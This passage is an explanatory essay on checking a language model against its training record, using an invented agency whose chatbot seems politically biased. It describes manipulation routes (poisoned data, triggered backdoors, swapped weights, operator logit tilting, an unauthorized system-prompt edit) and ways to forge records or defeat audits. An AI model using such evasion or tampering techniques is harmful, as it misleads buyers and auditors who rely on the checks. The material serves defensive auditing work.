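# Checking a trained AI model against its training record: provenance and the detection of manipulation

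## What a model is compared with, and what the comparison can show

A language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. An automatic process called training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against example text. Nobody can read directly from the finished weights which text went into training or who handled the file afterwards. A buyer who wants to know where a model came from (its provenance), or whether somebody altered it for their own ends, therefore has to compare it with a baseline, such as an older copy of the model or a profile of how it used to answer. The comparison can show more if the trainer, the party that trained the model, also kept a training record, which consists of the data and their order, the code and settings, and copies of the weights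 saved during training. The party that does the checking is called the verifier.

In an invented example, a public agency buys a language model to answer citizens' questions. The supplier hands over the finished weights and a training record in 1,000 segments, and a contractor runs the model behind the agency's chat page. Some months later, users complain that the answers favour one political party. There are several possible explanations, which look much the same from the chat page. Somebody may have planted party material in the training data, or the supplier may have trained on leaflets that it left out of the record. A person with server access may have swapped the weights file, or the contractor may have quietly added a sentence to the instructions that accompany every question. It is also possible that nobody interfered and the model picked up a bias from ordinary web text, or that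 the users are wrong.

### How ordered data become weights

Training begins with random weights. The computer takes a small batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them (the loss), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one such step as

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ₋₁ stands for all the weights before the step, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the order of the data matters as well as their content. A toy model with a single weight w makes this visible. Let w start at 0, let the loss on an example x be ½(w − x)², and let η be 0.5, so that each step moves the weight halfway towards the example. Train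 on a 4 and then on a 0, and the weight goes to 2 and back to 1. Train on the 0 first and it ends at 2. Same data, different model.

Real training runs can have many thousands of steps. The Pythia models, a research suite with public data and weights, took 143,000 steps each, on batches of 1,024 text sequences. Trainers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, only at intervals. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart for most of the run (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). The stretch between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment, so the agency's 1,000 segments come with 1,001 checkpoints. These are numbered by checkpoint rather than by step, from W₀, the random start, to W₁₀₀₀, the model that the agency bought.

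The starting weights and the shuffling of documents into batches are random, but a program generates this randomness from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. If a trainer records the seeds, others can repeat the shuffle. A new seed can change the content of the training sequences as well as their order. The Pythia software, for example, shuffles whole documents before it packs them into sequences of fixed length, so a different seed produces sequences that no other run contains.

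A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different string, and if the function is sound, nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same string. A trainer who publishes the hash of a checkpoint or dataset commits to it, because anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that it is the same file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing a list of claims about a training run (datasets, code, settings, seeds, hardware) and using a hash to tie the list to the exact bytes that go into service. The signature shows who made the claims and which file they concern, but not whether they are true.

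Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much a record can hold. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for the whole course of development. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A middle stage used 100 billion tokens of more selective material, and the models were then extended to handle long documents. Finally, post-training used example answers, preference comparisons and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. For the larger model, the team ran the middle stage twice in parallel and merged the results, and it repeated the post-training stages with different settings. The agency's row of 1,000 segments is therefore a simplification. A real record also has to account for merges and for the choice among rival runs, since someone could use that choice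 to select the version with the tilt.

### Four baselines

The most direct baseline is a stored copy of the finished weights, or a hash of that copy. If the hash matches that of the model being checked, the two files are identical. Otherwise, something has changed, but the hashes don't show what, because a malicious edit and a harmless conversion to a more compact number format both produce an unrelated hash.

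An earlier checkpoint will differ from the finished model because training continued in between, so this comparison examines the change itself. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a method that takes the difference between a trusted base checkpoint and a later one, and scores how closely it resembles the differences produced by deliberately harmful training runs, compared with those from harmless runs. The method does not prompt the model or use its training data, but it needs a bank of example runs (up to 16 of each kind). Those runs concern compliance with harmful requests, so checking for party bias would first require building a new bank.

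The comparison also needs a base that is what it seems to be. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) examines a related audit, which checks for edits that remove a model's refusals. In both cases tried, an attacker defeated that audit without any training by naming an already edited model as the base. The agency faces a milder form of this problem, since comparing W₁₀₀₀ with W₉₀₀ is of little use if the bias entered in segment 300.

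A reference run is a separate training run that the verifier carries out to learn what honest training looks like. Even a faithful repeat of the recipe can produce a different model. Van der Wal and colleagues made nine extra runs at each of five model sizes, changing only the seeds. Overall accuracy stayed much the same, but on two multiple-choice tests the agreement between runs on individual answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on about five questions in eight.

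Two of the runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss, although nobody had attacked them. Scores for gender bias also varied widely, which the team attributed to unreliable bias tests rather than real differences between the models. All of these models were small (at most 410 million parameters, or weights), and larger ones may vary less between runs. Even so, the agency would want several reference runs before calling a tilt toward one party abnormal, and each full-size run costs about as much as the original training.

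A profile of a model's answers can be built without access to its weights. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes sending a chat service prompts on sensitive topics at regular intervals and sampling its responses, so that a statistical test can separate a real shift from ordinary variation. Interpreting a shift requires knowing which model answered. During the thirteen months and 248,400 calls of *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit of commercial models, two of the models were retired, one disappeared from the service and one changed while keeping its name. A profile therefore needs a date and a model identity to serve as a baseline. The audit also found the bias it was measuring in every model. The agency should be careful here, since a bias that all models share is poor evidence that someone tampered with this one.

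### Four questions that run together

"Did somebody rig the model?" bundles several questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another:

- Is the deployed model the recorded one?
- Did the recorded training produce it?
- Was that training itself acceptable?
- Does the model behave as its baseline did?

A verifier can check whether the deployed model is the recorded one by comparing files, provided the verifier can access the file actually in service. A matching hash does not show how the weights were produced. To check that, the verifier has to work on the record, for instance by replay, which means rerunning a recorded segment from its starting checkpoint and checking whether the result is close to the recorded end.

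A mismatch there can have an innocent cause. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found that the public dataset for reproducing one of the Olmo 3 models changed after training, when a placeholder replaced some redacted documents. Anyone who replays those parts of training from the public data trains on slightly different text than the original model did.

Even if the file matches and every segment replays, the record may truthfully list 40,000 press releases from one political party, with hashes. Whether training on them was acceptable depends on a standard from outside the record, and people disagree about that standard. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems used by the US government, notes that the term "neutral" is contested and that official assessments of bias easily become political.

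They nevertheless rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying form of subversion, because an evaluator can find it by prompting the model repeatedly on political topics. This probably works for detecting a bias, but they concede that tracing it back to particular training examples is difficult. Comparing the model's behaviour over time can also miss the bias. If the press releases were in the data from the start, the answers on day 200 will match those on day 1, and the agency will get a reassuring result that has no bearing on the complaint.

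### Where manipulation gets in

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for manipulating a model. An outsider can poison pretraining data by planting text on public web pages, but won't know whether it will survive the trainer's filters. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison them, but an insider can study the filters and write material that passes them.

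The trainer can also interfere with the training updates by training on something the record omits or by inventing checkpoints. After training, someone can edit the weights or swap the whole file. Banerjee and Aarne expect crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, to stand out against the saved checkpoints. They worry more about swaps and recommend signed checkpoints and checksums (hashes used to detect changes).

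The remaining entry point leaves the weights alone. A deployed system wraps the model in standing instructions, document retrieval and software that picks each next word, and Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows with a short piece of algebra why answers alone can't separate the wrapping from the model. Let P(w) be the probability that the model gives to the next word w, and Q(w) the probability that the operator would prefer. Before the software draws a word, it adds

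log( Q(w) / P(w) )

to the model's raw score for each candidate. The served probabilities then equal Q exactly, provided that the operator wants no word to which the model gives zero probability.

Suppose a model would name party A or party B with probability 0.5 each. Adding 0.34 to A's logit and subtracting 0.51 from B's changes the split to 70 to 30. A different model that had been trained to a 70 to 30 split, with no outside adjustment, would give the same answers at the same rates. Camargo's paper is conceptual and documents no operator adjusting outputs this way. The agency can distinguish the two cases because it holds the weights and can put the same questions to the model without anything added around it. If the tilt disappears, it came from what was added.

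Manipulation through instructions has happened. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each user's question, and had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the edit bypassed the company's review process, and xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on. This is xAI's own account, but if it is correct, a hash check of Grok's weights that day would not have detected the change.

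| Point of entry | In the agency's case | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Party press releases among the recorded documents | Was that training itself acceptable? |
| Training updates | Leaflets in the training but missing from the record | Did the recorded training produce the model? |
| Finished weights | Somebody edits or swaps the file after delivery | Is the deployed model the recorded one? |
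| Instructions and software | A hidden sentence from the contractor | Does the model behave as its baseline did? |

The distinctions between the rows are less clear in practice. If the supplier edits the weights before anyone takes a hash, the edited file becomes the stored copy and the deployed model matches it exactly. Only the last recorded segment can then reveal the edit, because it no longer leads to W₁₀₀₀. Comparing answers could in principle detect an intrusion at any of these points, but only if the baseline predates the intrusion and the verifier asks questions that reveal it. A backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, will usually escape detection because the test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger.

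### Who trained it, and on what

Checks on the training record come from two research ideas with different aims. The first is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed to settle who had trained a model. When two companies claim the same leaked model, the one that can produce the intermediate checkpoints and the order of the batches has presumably trained it. The same evidence lets a firm that outsources training check that a worker did its share. In both cases, the cheat they had in mind wants to avoid the computation, so the scheme works as long as forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts that the scheme soon failed, because later work showed how to construct passing logs with less computation.

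Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to regulation, where the trainer is the suspect. In his proposal, chips log occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory and the trainer keeps a record that accounts for each snapshot, so that inspectors can check compliance with rules on data or on the amount of computation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave the name proof-of-training-data to the resulting problem of finding a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights.

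Verifying what data a model was trained on is much harder than settling who owns the model. A company that wants to hide forbidden data has already paid for one training run and may be willing to pay for an expensive forgery, so the protocol has to withstand any forgery that is computationally feasible. It also has to stop the trainer from finding a second, innocent-looking dataset that really would produce the same weights if trained on.

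Choi and colleagues offered a set of tests rather than a proof, and they acknowledged that the tests can miss small additions of data and small changes to the weights, either of which could carry a backdoor. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that evidence that a model learned from every declared document does not rule out undeclared ones. In their own system, the trainer produces evidence during training, at each update. This matters to the agency because a few hundred party leaflets in two or three of its 1,000 segments would be a small addition of the kind Choi and colleagues' tests can miss.

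## Keeping a training record that can be trusted later

Whether anyone can investigate the agency's complaint depends largely on what the supplier saved during training. If it kept only the finished weights and a description of the data, no one can later recover the order of the batches or the model's state at segment 300.

### What to save

Choi and colleagues want the record to hold the ordered data, the checkpoints and whatever else someone would need to repeat the training, such as the choice of model and optimizer, the loss function, the seeds and possibly details of software and hardware. In *SciCheck*, which combines statistical tests with partial replay, the trainer's record of a single segment holds the weights at its start and end, the batch numbers, the state of the optimizer, and the state of any random alterations to the data (such as flipped images).

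| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the data | The trainer can later hand over a different dataset |
| Order of the data | Nobody can replay a segment, even with every document at hand |
| Code and settings | The verifier has to guess how large each step was |
| Software and hardware versions | The verifier can't tell rounding differences from tampering |
| Random seeds | Nobody can regenerate the starting weights or the shuffle |
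| Optimizer state | Honest segments fail the replay |
| Checkpoints | The verifier has to rerun everything from the start |
| Evaluation scores | Nobody can show what the trainer knew at the time |

The optimizer state is easy to overlook. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and common ones such as Adam use running averages of earlier gradients as well as the current one. Take the one-weight model again and give it a simple memory v, half of which carries over to the next step:

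v = ½·v_previous + (w − x),  w_new = w − ½·v

Training starts with w and v at 0 and runs for two steps on the example 4. The first step gives v = −4 and w = 2, and the second gives v = −4 and w = 4. If the trainer saved a checkpoint between the two steps but stored only w, a verifier who replays the second step has to start with v = 0 and gets w = 3 instead of 4. Even though nobody cheated, the replay is off by 1 in a segment that moved the weight by 2.

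Some of the items overlap. A newer version of the program may shuffle differently from the same seed, so it is safer to store the order too. A verifier who has the checkpoints can measure the evaluation scores again, but the original scores are still worth keeping because they show whether the supplier had already seen a tilt in segment 300 and carried on.

How often to save checkpoints depends on how they will be checked. Choi and colleagues test whether a document was used in the segment of training where the record places it, which requires at least two checkpoints per epoch (one pass through the data).

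### One short value for a whole dataset

A single hash over a dataset can't show which document changed. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane) addresses this with VAMP, a Microsoft design from 2021 that attaches a signed manifest (a file of descriptions and hashes) to each dataset, program and model. For large datasets, VAMP hashes consecutive chunks. Verifying every batch during training requires a hash per batch. Because the best batch size is often found only by tuning, the trainer may have to prepare hashes for every size it might use.

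A Merkle tree avoids the problem by hashing each document separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. With four documents d₁ to d₄, a hash function H, and ∘ for joining two strings end to end:

h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄)

R = H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄)

The trainer publishes only the root, R. Later the verifier asks for the third document, and the trainer hands over d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes d₃, joins the result to h₄ and hashes again to get h₃₄, then joins h₁₂ to h₃₄ and hashes once more. If the result is R, the verifier knows that d₃ is the document the trainer committed to in third place, without having seen the other three.

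The proof grows by only one hash each time the collection doubles, so ten hashes are enough for the agency's 1,000 segments and thirty for a billion documents. But the tree can only prove that something is in the record. If the supplier never entered a leaflet, requests to the supplier won't reveal it.

*SciCheck* applies the same construction to checkpoints, with one root per epoch. It acknowledges a gap in its protocol as described. The committed segments need not form one continuous run, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The verifier can close this gap with little computation by comparing the hash of the weights at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, and the final hash with that of the submitted model. For the agency, that means checking the 999 joins between segments and checking that W₁₀₀₀ matches the submitted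 model.

### Signatures, clocks and ledgers

A root hash in the supplier's own files is weak evidence, since the supplier can replace it. In VAMP, the maker of a dataset or model signs its manifest with a private key, and a certificate from a recognised authority links the key to a name. Anyone can then check who signed the manifest and whether the content has changed since.

The date on a signature is less secure. Stokes and colleagues point out that it comes from a local clock, which an attacker can set. The signer can instead have an independent authority time-stamp the hash, or enter the hash in an append-only ledger, a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. VAMP uses such a ledger mainly as a public audit trail, but the ledger also preserves the order in which objects appeared. It returns a receipt that lets a user later check an entry without consulting the ledger.

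Even a sound time-stamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, and the file could be much older. A supplier could in principle finish training in secret and then release the hashes of its checkpoints week by week, as if training were still going on.

Committing during training is still much better than committing afterwards. Choi and colleagues note that a fake record for a finished model is easy to make if nothing constrains it, because the trainer can declare that training started from the final weights. A trainer that commits to its dataset before the first step, and to each checkpoint as it appears, has to decide what to claim before it knows how the model will turn out. If the agency's supplier had done this, it could not have deleted the party press releases from the record after the first newspaper article about the tilt.

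Suppose instead that the supplier planned from the start to hide some leaflets. It commits to a dataset without them, trains on that dataset with the leaflets mixed in, and commits to the checkpoints this training produced. Every hash, signature and date is in order, so the deception shows only when somebody replays a training segment that contained leaflets and gets different weights.

Somebody other than the trainer also has to hold the commitments, because whoever controls all the copies of a ledger can rebuild it with different contents. A trainer might also commit to several versions of its record and reveal only the convenient one, unless everybody has agreed on one place where commitments count. *SciCheck* partly prevents this by having the trainer post a full specification of each candidate run before training it for verification, and by keeping every specification on the ledger along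 with the verdict. Exploratory runs stay off the ledger, though, so the agency would learn how many candidates the supplier submitted, but not how many it tried in private.

VAMP can also record how one object derives from another. The manifest of a fine-tuned model (one trained further from an existing model) points to the manifest of its base, and a model's manifest can point to several datasets or component models. That would suit a model assembled in stages, like Olmo 3. The key fields, adapted with minor changes from a system for photos and video, cover identifiers, origins and hashes, but not seeds, optimizer states or intermediate checkpoints. Stokes and colleagues present VAMP as a way to prevent poisoning, which is right for data that somebody alters after the creator has signed them, but data poisoned before signing will still pass its checks.

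### A seed that depends on every document

A forger can try to fit a false record to a finished model in two well-known ways. The first is to choose starting weights that look random but are close to the final ones. Statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out. The second is to choose training examples that push the weights where the forger wants them. In the one-weight model, where each step moves the weight halfway towards the example, a forger who wants to move the weight from 1 to 3 needs only the example 5. With a real model, the forger would make small changes to existing documents, write new ones or rearrange the old ones. This second method requires knowing the current weights when picking the next example.

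Choi and colleagues take away both choices by computing the random seed s from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here d₁ to dₐ are all the documents, and s_rand is a 32-bit number the trainer picks so that it can run the same data more than once. Two publicly known generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The last documents in that order stay out of training and serve as test material, so the trainer can't choose those either. A verifier can recompute s from the hashes without seeing any text.

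Suppose the supplier trained on a party leaflet and now wants to show a recipe in its place. The swap changes that document's hash, and therefore s. This produces unrelated starting weights and a new order for the other documents, even though their text is unchanged. The saved checkpoints still carry traces of the old order, because a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. To make the false dataset fit, the supplier would have to find a version of it whose own starting weights and order led, through honest training, to the same W₁₀₀₀. It can keep changing the recipe or s_rand, but each attempt produces another random start.

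No one has proven how hard this forgery is. Choi and colleagues argue informally from a symmetry of neural networks: swapping units within a layer doesn't change the model's answers. A layer of only 10 units therefore has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Training is equally likely to reach any of them, but a forger needs the one that matches the finished model. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which isn't always true. It fails for linear models, where training ends near the same weights from almost any start, and the one-weight toy has the same weakness. Choi and colleagues also knew of no way to write examples that push a model in a chosen direction regardless of its current weights, but they don't rule one out.

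The dataset also has to be large. Ten documents have only 3,628,800 possible orders, so in a tiny later stage of training a forger could replace one document and try values of s_rand until one reproduced the old order. For later stages of ordinary size, the trainer only has to compute a new seed for each new dataset and continue training from the current weights.

The derived seed makes it hard to substitute one dataset for another, but it doesn't stop the supplier from adding data. The supplier can compute s honestly from the documents it declares and then add undeclared leaflets to the batches. It can also train with several values of s_rand and deliver the model whose bias it likes best, and the record of the chosen run will still be flawless.

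### Data that the model generates itself

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It writes several answers to a prompt. A program, another model or a person then scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3's post-training included reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, no one can hash the model's answers before training, because they depend on weights that the model reaches only during training. The derived seed fails here because it relies on the trainer fixing the data without knowing the weights that the data will update. The trainer knows those weights when the answers appear, so it can generate a hundred answers and use the eight that push the model the way it wants. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't cover this case or the joint training of several models, and they leave a defence to future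 work.

They don't specify what a trainer should log instead, but the mechanics suggest most of it. The trainer can still commit to the prompts, their order and the scoring program in advance. For each update it would then have to save:

- the answers that the model wrote, including those the trainer discarded;
- the reward for each answer, and a hash of whatever produced the reward;
- the sampling seeds and settings, and the checkpoint that generated the answers.

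The log needs to include the answers themselves, because a verifier may not be able to regenerate them exactly from the checkpoint and the seeds. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and everything after that word may then differ. The seeds could still be useful, because if the trainer must derive them from an earlier commitment, it can't keep sampling until it likes the result without leaving a gap in the log. This idea is untested, and it would only help if someone regenerated some of the answers.

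The rewards deserve the most attention in a case like the agency's, because the scorer can give slightly higher scores to answers that flatter one party even when the prompts are perfectly balanced between parties. The verifier can rerun the scorer if it is a program or a model, but if people gave the scores, the log can only record what they decided.

### Storage

The checkpoints take up far more space than the commitments, which take up almost none. Suppose the agency's model has 7 billion weights, each stored in 4 bytes, and the optimizer keeps two more numbers of the same size for each weight. One checkpoint then takes 84 gigabytes, and all 1,001 take about 84 terabytes. The full list of hashes, at 32 bytes each, takes about 32 kilobytes.

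*SciCheck* reduces storage by letting the trainer delete some checkpoints after each epoch. The trainer first commits to that epoch's checkpoints, then a random draw decides which segments the verifier will check, and the trainer keeps only the checkpoints for those segments. For three kinds of small network, peak storage was 5 to 17 times lower than when every checkpoint was kept. At about 300,000 weights, the largest saving cut storage from 2,312 megabytes to 140, and the smallest from 292 to 60. These figures were calculated by multiplying the size of a real checkpoint by the number each scheme keeps, because *SciCheck* does not implement the ledger commitments.

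The storage saving may not carry over to language models. The test networks were trained for 25 epochs, so each epoch held a twenty-fifth of the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model for slightly less than one epoch. In a run that short, the trainer would have to commit and delete checkpoints more than once per epoch to save any storage.

Deleting parts of the record as training proceeds also shows the trainer which segments have been selected for checking so far. If the verifier has announced that it will check ten segments, a trainer who has seen the tenth selection can safely fabricate all later segments. *SciCheck* suggests selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that past selections reveal nothing about future ones.

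A more serious problem for the agency is that the complaint arrives months after delivery, when the supplier would already have deleted most of the segments and nobody could check when the tilt appeared. Per-epoch deletion works for a single inspection at the time of training, but a buyer who may have new questions in two years needs the checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to spare the verifier expensive hardware that could also serve as a compromise on storage. The verifier picks a stretch of training, and the trainer reruns it, saving checkpoints at closer intervals. A supplier that kept every tenth checkpoint would need about 8.4 terabytes instead of 84 and could recreate the others on request. The recreated checkpoints are weaker evidence, however, because rounding differences will probably keep them from matching the hashes of the deleted originals. Only the checkpoints at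 the two ends of the stretch can be firmly linked to the original commitments.

### What governments ask for

Organisations mostly keep records for other reasons, such as tracking security flaws. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in software, and the version for AI adds models and datasets. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes the US agency CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, worked with the European Commission to publish a voluntary list of minimum elements for such inventories.

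The list has 50 elements in seven groups. Several belong in any training record: a hash of the model, a hash of each dataset, the origin and processing of the data, the training techniques, and a signature and timestamp for the whole inventory. The list has no element for the order of the data, the seeds, the optimizer state or the intermediate checkpoints. Whoever compiles the inventory may enter the model's hash as unknown if they can't access the model file. The inventory would help the agency find out which model and datasets the supplier says it used, but the agency could not use it to replay any segment of the training. The working group cautions that an inventory needs to be connected to other security tools to protect a supply chain.

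CISA and its partners also updated their list for ordinary software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that these elements apply to all software and that AI systems may need more.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties rather than recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 inventory could help companies meet some of them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the architecture and number of parameters among the required contents, and the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX lists the computing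 resources, training time and energy consumption. The detail required depends on the model's size and risk.

Other recipients get different information. Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems are entitled to know the type and provenance of its training data and how it was curated, according to the text of Annex XII published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The public gets a summary of the training content on the official template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the European Union's *Annex IV* (2024) calls for datasheets on the training methods and datasets where relevant.

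These documents could help the agency catch the supplier in a contradiction, for example if the summary mentions no political material and the agency finds 40,000 press releases in the data. But an inventory, a datasheet and a summary are all claims by the party under suspicion. Hashing and signing them establishes what the supplier claimed and when, not whether the claims are true. A total for computing resources and a description of the data also wouldn't be enough to test the supplier's claim by replaying the training.

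An agency that wants to be able to test a model's training record should have the contract require the supplier to keep the batch order, the seeds, and checkpoints with their optimizer state for as long as the model is in service. It could also have the supplier send it a Merkle root every day of training, which would cost almost nothing. These terms have to be agreed before training starts, because for a finished model the agency can only commit to whatever record the supplier chooses to hand over.

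## Checking which model is deployed

The agency's contractor says its server runs W₁₀₀₀, the model the agency bought. An inspector who can copy the files off the server can check this in minutes with a hash. Someone who can only type questions into the chat page needs a statistical test or a cryptographic proof, and both take far more work.

### Unchanged files

A model usually comes as a directory of files. The weights often fill several of them, and others hold the network's settings and the tokenizer, a table for cutting text into tokens. Changing any of these files can change the model's answers, so the verifier has to check them all.

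*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common format for signing such a directory, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed with several companies. Like Microsoft's VAMP, the format uses a signed manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, its manifest lists the path and hash of every file, so a verifier can tell which files have changed.

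The verifier also has to name the signer it expects. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing program, the command for checking a model includes a claimed identity and the service that vouches for it. Without this check, the contractor could alter the weights, sign the result itself and present a valid signature. According to OpenSSF, the program also supports self-signed certificates, in which signers vouch for themselves. The agency can rely on such a certificate if the supplier provided its key when they agreed the contract, but not if the key arrived with the model.

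If the files and the signature both match, the agency's weights are bit-for-bit identical to those the supplier signed. Some publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that these signatures cover only stored files, not the model's answers or the origin of its training data. A contractor could therefore keep the signed files on disk for inspectors and load different ones into the graphics processors. Serving software that refuses unsigned files will stop an outside intruder, but not the contractor, who controls the software. An inspector should at least hash the files and then watch the server load them.

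### Converted and fine-tuned files

Hashes often fail for innocent reasons. At 4 bytes each, the 7 billion weights of the agency's model take up 28 gigabytes. Stored in 4 bits each, they take up 3.5 gigabytes and fit on much cheaper hardware. This kind of compression is called quantization. In its simplest form, the converter picks a step size s for a group of weights and stores each weight w as a whole number:

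q = round(w / s)

The server then computes with s·q in place of w. If s is 0.1, the weights 0.32, −0.14 and 0.07 become 3, −1 and 1, and the server works with 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1.

The verifier can account for the changed hash by repeating the conversion. The contractor declares which program, version and settings it used, and the verifier runs the same conversion on W₁₀₀₀. Rounding a given number always gives the same result, so the two converted models should be identical. If the program used a sample of text to decide how to round, as some do, the contractor has to hand over the sample too. File formats can also store a creation date or arrange the layers differently, which changes the file's hash without changing any weights, so it is safer to hash the numbers in each layer separately.

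If the verifier can't reproduce the conversion exactly, perhaps because the old version of the program is gone, it can still measure how far apart the two results are in each layer l:

dₗ = ‖Aₗ − Bₗ‖ / ‖Bₗ‖

Here A stands for the deployed weights, B for the verifier's own conversion, and ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squares. Small differences of similar size in every layer suggest a different software version. If three layers out of 32 differ far more than the rest, the contractor needs to explain why.

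In a layer with millions of weights, a large change to a few of them barely changes dₗ, so the verifier should also check individual weights. Rounding to the nearest step changes a weight by at most s/2, which is 0.05 in the example. If the contractor had raised the first weight from 0.32 to 0.38 before converting, the server would use 0.4. That differs from the recorded value by 0.08, more than the limit of 0.05.

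Some conversion methods deliberately round certain weights to the farther of the two neighbouring steps, to compensate for rounding errors elsewhere in the layer. They might turn 0.32 into 0.4 rather than 0.3, for example. A verifier who tolerates this has to accept either step for every weight, which leaves a dishonest contractor with 7 billion small choices. That could well be enough to bias the model's answers, so it's worth some effort to repeat the conversion exactly.

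Fine-tuning changes the weights for real. The contractor may say, for example, that it trained the model a little further on the agency's own forms and letters. A popular technique called LoRA leaves the original weights W alone and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product the contractor adds at the end:

W′ = W + B·A

If the contractor hands over B and A, the verifier can add their product to the recorded checkpoint and compare the result with the deployed weights, layer by layer as before. A match accounts for the whole difference between the two models, but the agency also needs a record of how the contractor trained B and A to find out whether the addition is harmless.

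### Disputed descent

Sometimes the verifier has no declared conversion to repeat. A supplier may claim to have trained a model from scratch when it altered someone else's, or a contractor may refuse to say where its weights came from. The verifier can then test whether two sets of weights derive from the same training run.

In April 2026 the network-equipment company Cisco released a free program for this, the Model Provenance Kit. It starts by comparing the two models' settings, such as the number of layers. If these don't settle the question, it compares the weights in five ways:

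- how the vectors that stand for different tokens lie in relation to each other;
- how the lengths of those vectors are distributed;
- the values in the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the cosine similarity of the weights in a sample of matching layers.

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and close to 0 for the weights of independently trained models. The program combines the five results into one score between 0 and 1 and treats two models as related if the score is at least 0.70. It ignores similarities between tokenizers, because unrelated models often use the same one.

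Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports 4 errors, an accuracy of 96%. The kit identified every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. All the errors involved models that had been drastically rebuilt, for example by shrinking 12 layers to 4 of half the width or by replacing the whole vocabulary. Those models descend from the originals, so the kit probably missed 4 related pairs and wrongly matched none. However, the announcement describes no case in which somebody deliberately disguised the weights, as a suspect might.

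Cisco's announcement says the kit can confidently class two models as related when their specifications are identical, but Cisco also warns there that a settings file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. An agency that wants to accuse a supplier should therefore insist on comparing the weights.

A score of 0.85 also comes without an error rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that have one. They rely on the same symmetry that makes forged records hard to fit, which is that swapping units within a layer leaves the model's answers unchanged. Neither the random starting weights nor ordinary training puts the units in any particular order. So if two models started independently, unit 17 in a layer of one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the same layer of the other than to resemble any other unit there.

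The test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, using every unit once, and then checks whether the numbers line up. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

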